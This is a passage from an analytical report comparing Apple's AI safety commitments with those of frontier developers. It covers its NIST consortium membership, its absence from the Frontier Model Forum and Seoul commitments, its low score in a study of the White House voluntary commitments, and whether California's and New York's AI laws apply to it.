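The rule is partly sensible, because a company could easily use its membership to suggest that the government had checked its products, and the fixed text explicitly rules that out. The text is also the clearest public confirmation that membership under the new terms still does not involve product testing. But the rule goes well beyond preventing false endorsements, since taken literally it would stop a member from truthfully announcing which task group it had joined or describing a method it had contributed.

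Silence since the summer of 2026 is therefore almost no evidence of how active a member is. A company would publish the same paragraph, or nothing, whether it sent ten researchers to every meeting or none.

Apple's silence before then is a little more informative, because some members did talk about their involvement. The Fast Mode reported in 2024 that NVIDIA planned to take part in working groups and make further contributions. BABL AI, a small firm that audits AI systems, publicised its consultant's part in the December 2024 meeting (Werner, 2024, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). BABL AI is no longer on the list. Apple had more than two years to make a similar statement and seems not to have done so. This is only slight evidence that it was not a leading contributor, because a small auditor has far more to gain from advertising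 its link with NIST than Apple does, and Apple says little about most of its unreleased work.

As NIST describes it, the restriction covers only statements about the consortium. It does not prevent a member from publishing a model card, its own safety scores or an account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities. The amendment therefore does not explain Apple's silence on those subjects, which began earlier.

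## Apple's commitments compared with those of frontier developers

Apple shares one or both memberships with the companies that build the most capable models. NIST also lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as consortium members, and the Partnership on AI lists all of these except Anthropic, whose status there is unconfirmed. Apple differs from these companies in arrangements that relate more directly to how a company tests and releases its own models.

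### Where Apple appears and where it does not

Several leading developers share safety research and information about risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The forum's *Membership* lists Amazon and the five companies above, but not Apple.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 companies that signed them promised, among other things, to publish a frontier safety framework, a document explaining which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

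The newest arrangement is an accord that President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it.

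| Tie | Apple | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST AI Consortium (October 2026 list) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House commitments | July 2024 | July 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
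| Seoul commitments (original signers, May 2024) | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice (first list, August 2025) | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Declined | Yes | Yes |
| Testing agreement with CAISI | Not listed | August 2024 | May 2026 | Not signed by late June 2026 | May 2026 | August 2024 |
| Published frontier safety framework | None known | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
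| White House accord (September 2026) | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |

A company missing from a list has not necessarily refused to join. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code, but there seems to be no report of Apple turning down any of these arrangements. A single absence is also weak evidence about a company, since Microsoft is plainly a frontier developer and is missing from the September accord. Apple's absence from so many lists is harder to attribute to chance or timing.

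Apple might be eligible to join the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must show that it can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. Apple may not train such models, but it now runs a service built on Google's technology for a very large number of people, which could count as deployment. The Forum also requires a track record of safety, shown through documentation, review processes and research. Apple would find this harder to show because it has published little about its safety tests. It is not public whether Apple has ever applied.

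The comparison with the Seoul list is more awkward for Apple because Samsung Electronics, its main rival in smartphones, was one of the 16 signers. Samsung is not usually counted among the frontier developers either, so a device maker could evidently sign.

### Testing agreements

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements cover both evaluations and research on AI capabilities and security, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

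*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that described Meta as the only holdout among major US developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) also reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models.

Apple had no announced agreement at that point. If Meta was nevertheless the only holdout, then whoever made that count did not regard Apple as a major developer. This is fairly good evidence that Washington does not either, although Apple could have an agreement that neither side has announced. The government's definition of a major developer might settle the matter, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026.

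Google's agreement may give the government some indirect knowledge of Apple's newest models, since Apple built them on Gemini. The agreement would not automatically cover Apple's own versions.

### What Apple promised the White House

Apple signed the White House commitments on 26 July 2024, a year after the first seven companies and ten months after a second group of eight. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) presented the signing as further proof that the commitments were a cornerstone of responsible AI. Apple may have signed later because it had no major generative AI product for the commitments to cover until it unveiled Apple Intelligence in June 2024.

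A signer makes eight promises:

1. to have people inside and outside the company attack its models in search of dangers before release
2. to share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. to protect the weights, or parameters, of unreleased models from theft
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
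6. to publish reports on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. to do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
8. to support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer detection

The red-teaming promise is more specific than the rest. It requires significant attention to whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical or radiological weapon or break into computer systems, whether the model could copy itself, and what it could do when connected to other tools. Apple's published accounts of its testing do not mention these dangers, though the company may have tested for them privately.

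Whether Apple was obliged to do so depends on which version of the commitments it signed. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. Apple has probably never built one, so that wording would have committed it to very little. For the second group of signers, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model at the time.

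The White House announcement does not specify which terms applied, but Apple probably signed the later ones, because those were current in July 2024. If so, the commitments cover each new model that is more capable than Apple's previous best. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable model, would almost certainly qualify.

The commitments have also remained in place since the end of the Biden administration, which collected them. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments.

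### How Apple scored

Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the companies were keeping their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on the White House's wording, and applied them to all 16 signers. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four indicators, which check whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

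Two members of the team independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A zero could therefore mean that a company had done nothing, or that it had done something but not published it by then.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. In the published version, Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The reported average is 52, 53 or 54 percent, depending on the version and page. The individual scores in the published paper average 52.5 percent.

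Apple came last with 4 of 30, or 13.3 percent. The five companies just above it each had 11. These are the indicators Apple met:

- It had joined a forum for developing shared safety standards, namely the NIST consortium.
- It had reported what its models can do.
- It had published research on AI safety.
- It had advanced privacy, through its research and through Private Cloud Compute.

All 16 companies met the indicators for joining a forum and for reporting capabilities, so only safety research and privacy distinguished Apple from any of the others. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for sharing information about risks through the consortium, or for sharing it with the government that way, because they found no evidence that members did either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements.

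Wang and colleagues scored Apple harshly on some items. They gave it a zero for reporting safety evaluations, which looks like a mistake, because they noted beside the score that Apple did report them, including how its models responded to hostile prompts and how harmful human graders found the output. Apple got no point for internal red teaming because it described manual and automatic tests without naming the risks they covered, although Amazon earned the point by describing manual tests by its staff. Cohere earned the point for external red teaming by joining a public contest, but Apple did not earn it for using outside testers.

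Suppose Apple had received all three points. It would have had 7 of 30, or 23 percent, and would still have come last.

The scoring for marking AI-generated content also distorts the comparison. Companies that made no audio or image models, including Anthropic, automatically received all four points. Apple makes image models and received none, because it had said it would label generated images but had not shown that it was doing so. Without those four indicators, Apple would have 4 of 26 points (15 percent) and the next-lowest companies 7 of 26 (27 percent). Apple would still rank last, but the gap would be half as large.

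A better defence is that Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it. That reasonably explains why Apple had not set up a reward scheme for people who find flaws in its models. It is less convincing for public reporting, because Apple released a long technical report on its models in the same month that it signed. Every other signer had stated what its models should not be used for, and Apple could have done so in a paragraph.

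The study also measures what companies disclose, not what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Apple might have excellent protection against model theft and prefer not to describe it. But that reasoning doesn't excuse its score on public reporting, because there Apple promised to disclose. It met one of the seven indicators for that commitment, or two if the apparent mistake is corrected. Anthropic met all seven and OpenAI met five.

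If Apple were scored again today, it would probably earn at least one more point because its developer guide now lists tasks for which its on-device model is unsuitable. But Apple left safety scores out of its 2025 technical report, so it would have a weaker claim to the point it arguably deserved in 2024.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, because Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a place where companies share information on risks. Those two points are worth less than 7 percentage points, so they explain only a small part of the gap. The gap is more likely due to the members' large safety teams and habit of publishing, which the Forum also considers when it admits a company.

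### Is a modest role enough for Apple?

The case for Apple is that its obligations are proportionate to its models' capabilities. Many AI safety measures exist because the most capable models might help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A company that trains weaker models adds less to those dangers. Wang and colleagues give this view some support. They criticised the White House for seeking the same commitments from companies with very different businesses, and recommended tailoring commitments to a company's place in the supply chain.

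The case against Apple is based on how many people it reaches. Apple has more than two billion active devices, and although many are too old for Apple Intelligence, a fault in one of its models could still affect more people than a fault in a stronger model with fewer users. Models less capable than frontier ones can still produce biased summaries, give bad advice and leak personal data. Apple also decides which other companies' models get a privileged place on its devices.

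The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, put a version of this argument to Apple's shareholders on 28 February 2024. It asked Apple to report on how it used AI in its business and to publish any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The federation was worried mainly about discrimination, job losses and the use of creative work without permission, not about catastrophic misuse. Apple had tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let it.

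Apple's board recommended that shareholders vote against the proposal. It argued that the request was too broad, that a report could reveal plans useful to competitors, and that the field was too new for such a report. The proposal failed, but about 37.5 percent of votes supported it, a high figure for a measure that management opposed.

Apple's objection about competitors had some force in February 2024, because it had not yet announced Apple Intelligence. But Apple could no longer say that it was too early to publish anything after July 2024, when it signed the White House commitments and promised to report publicly on its models' limits, safety tests and effects on society. Those commitments covered particular models, while the unions had asked about Apple's use of AI throughout its business.

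Lawmakers in California and New York have mostly taken the view that duties should follow capability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Apple passes the revenue test easily. The computing test is another matter, because its 2025 server model took roughly $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the rough estimate given earlier:

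$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.4 \times 10^{24}} \approx 70$$

Apple would have had to use about 70 times as much computing power for SB 53 to cover that model. The number of users does not affect whether the law covers a model.

It is less clear whether the newer models exceed the computing threshold in California's SB 53. The total includes the original training run and any later training that a developer applies to an existing model. Cloud Pro might exceed the threshold if Google's work on Gemini counts towards the total for Apple's version, but it probably does not if only Apple's own training counts. Apple has not published the figures, and no regulator or court seems to have ruled on a case like this. Apple does not appear to have published a framework of the kind SB 53 requires, which suggests that the company thinks the law does not cover it.

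New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law, so the same doubt applies. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, so it could have applied to a company that built its models from another company's. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the original wording is a poor guide to Apple's position under the act.

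The limited capability of Apple's models is therefore a reasonable excuse for not having a frontier safety framework, at least for the models it trained before the Google deal. It is a weak excuse for not publishing safety results. Apple promised to publish them when it signed the White House commitments, and under the terms that probably apply, that promise covers its own best models, however far they are from the frontier.

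Apple was also a launch partner in Project Glasswing, alongside Google and Microsoft. Anthropic started the programme in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. Apple was an obvious choice because a serious flaw in the iPhone's software puts a very large number of people at risk. This practical safety work may well protect more people than a seat on a committee. But Apple takes part as a maker of software that needs defending, and outsiders can't learn from its use of Anthropic's model how it tests its own.
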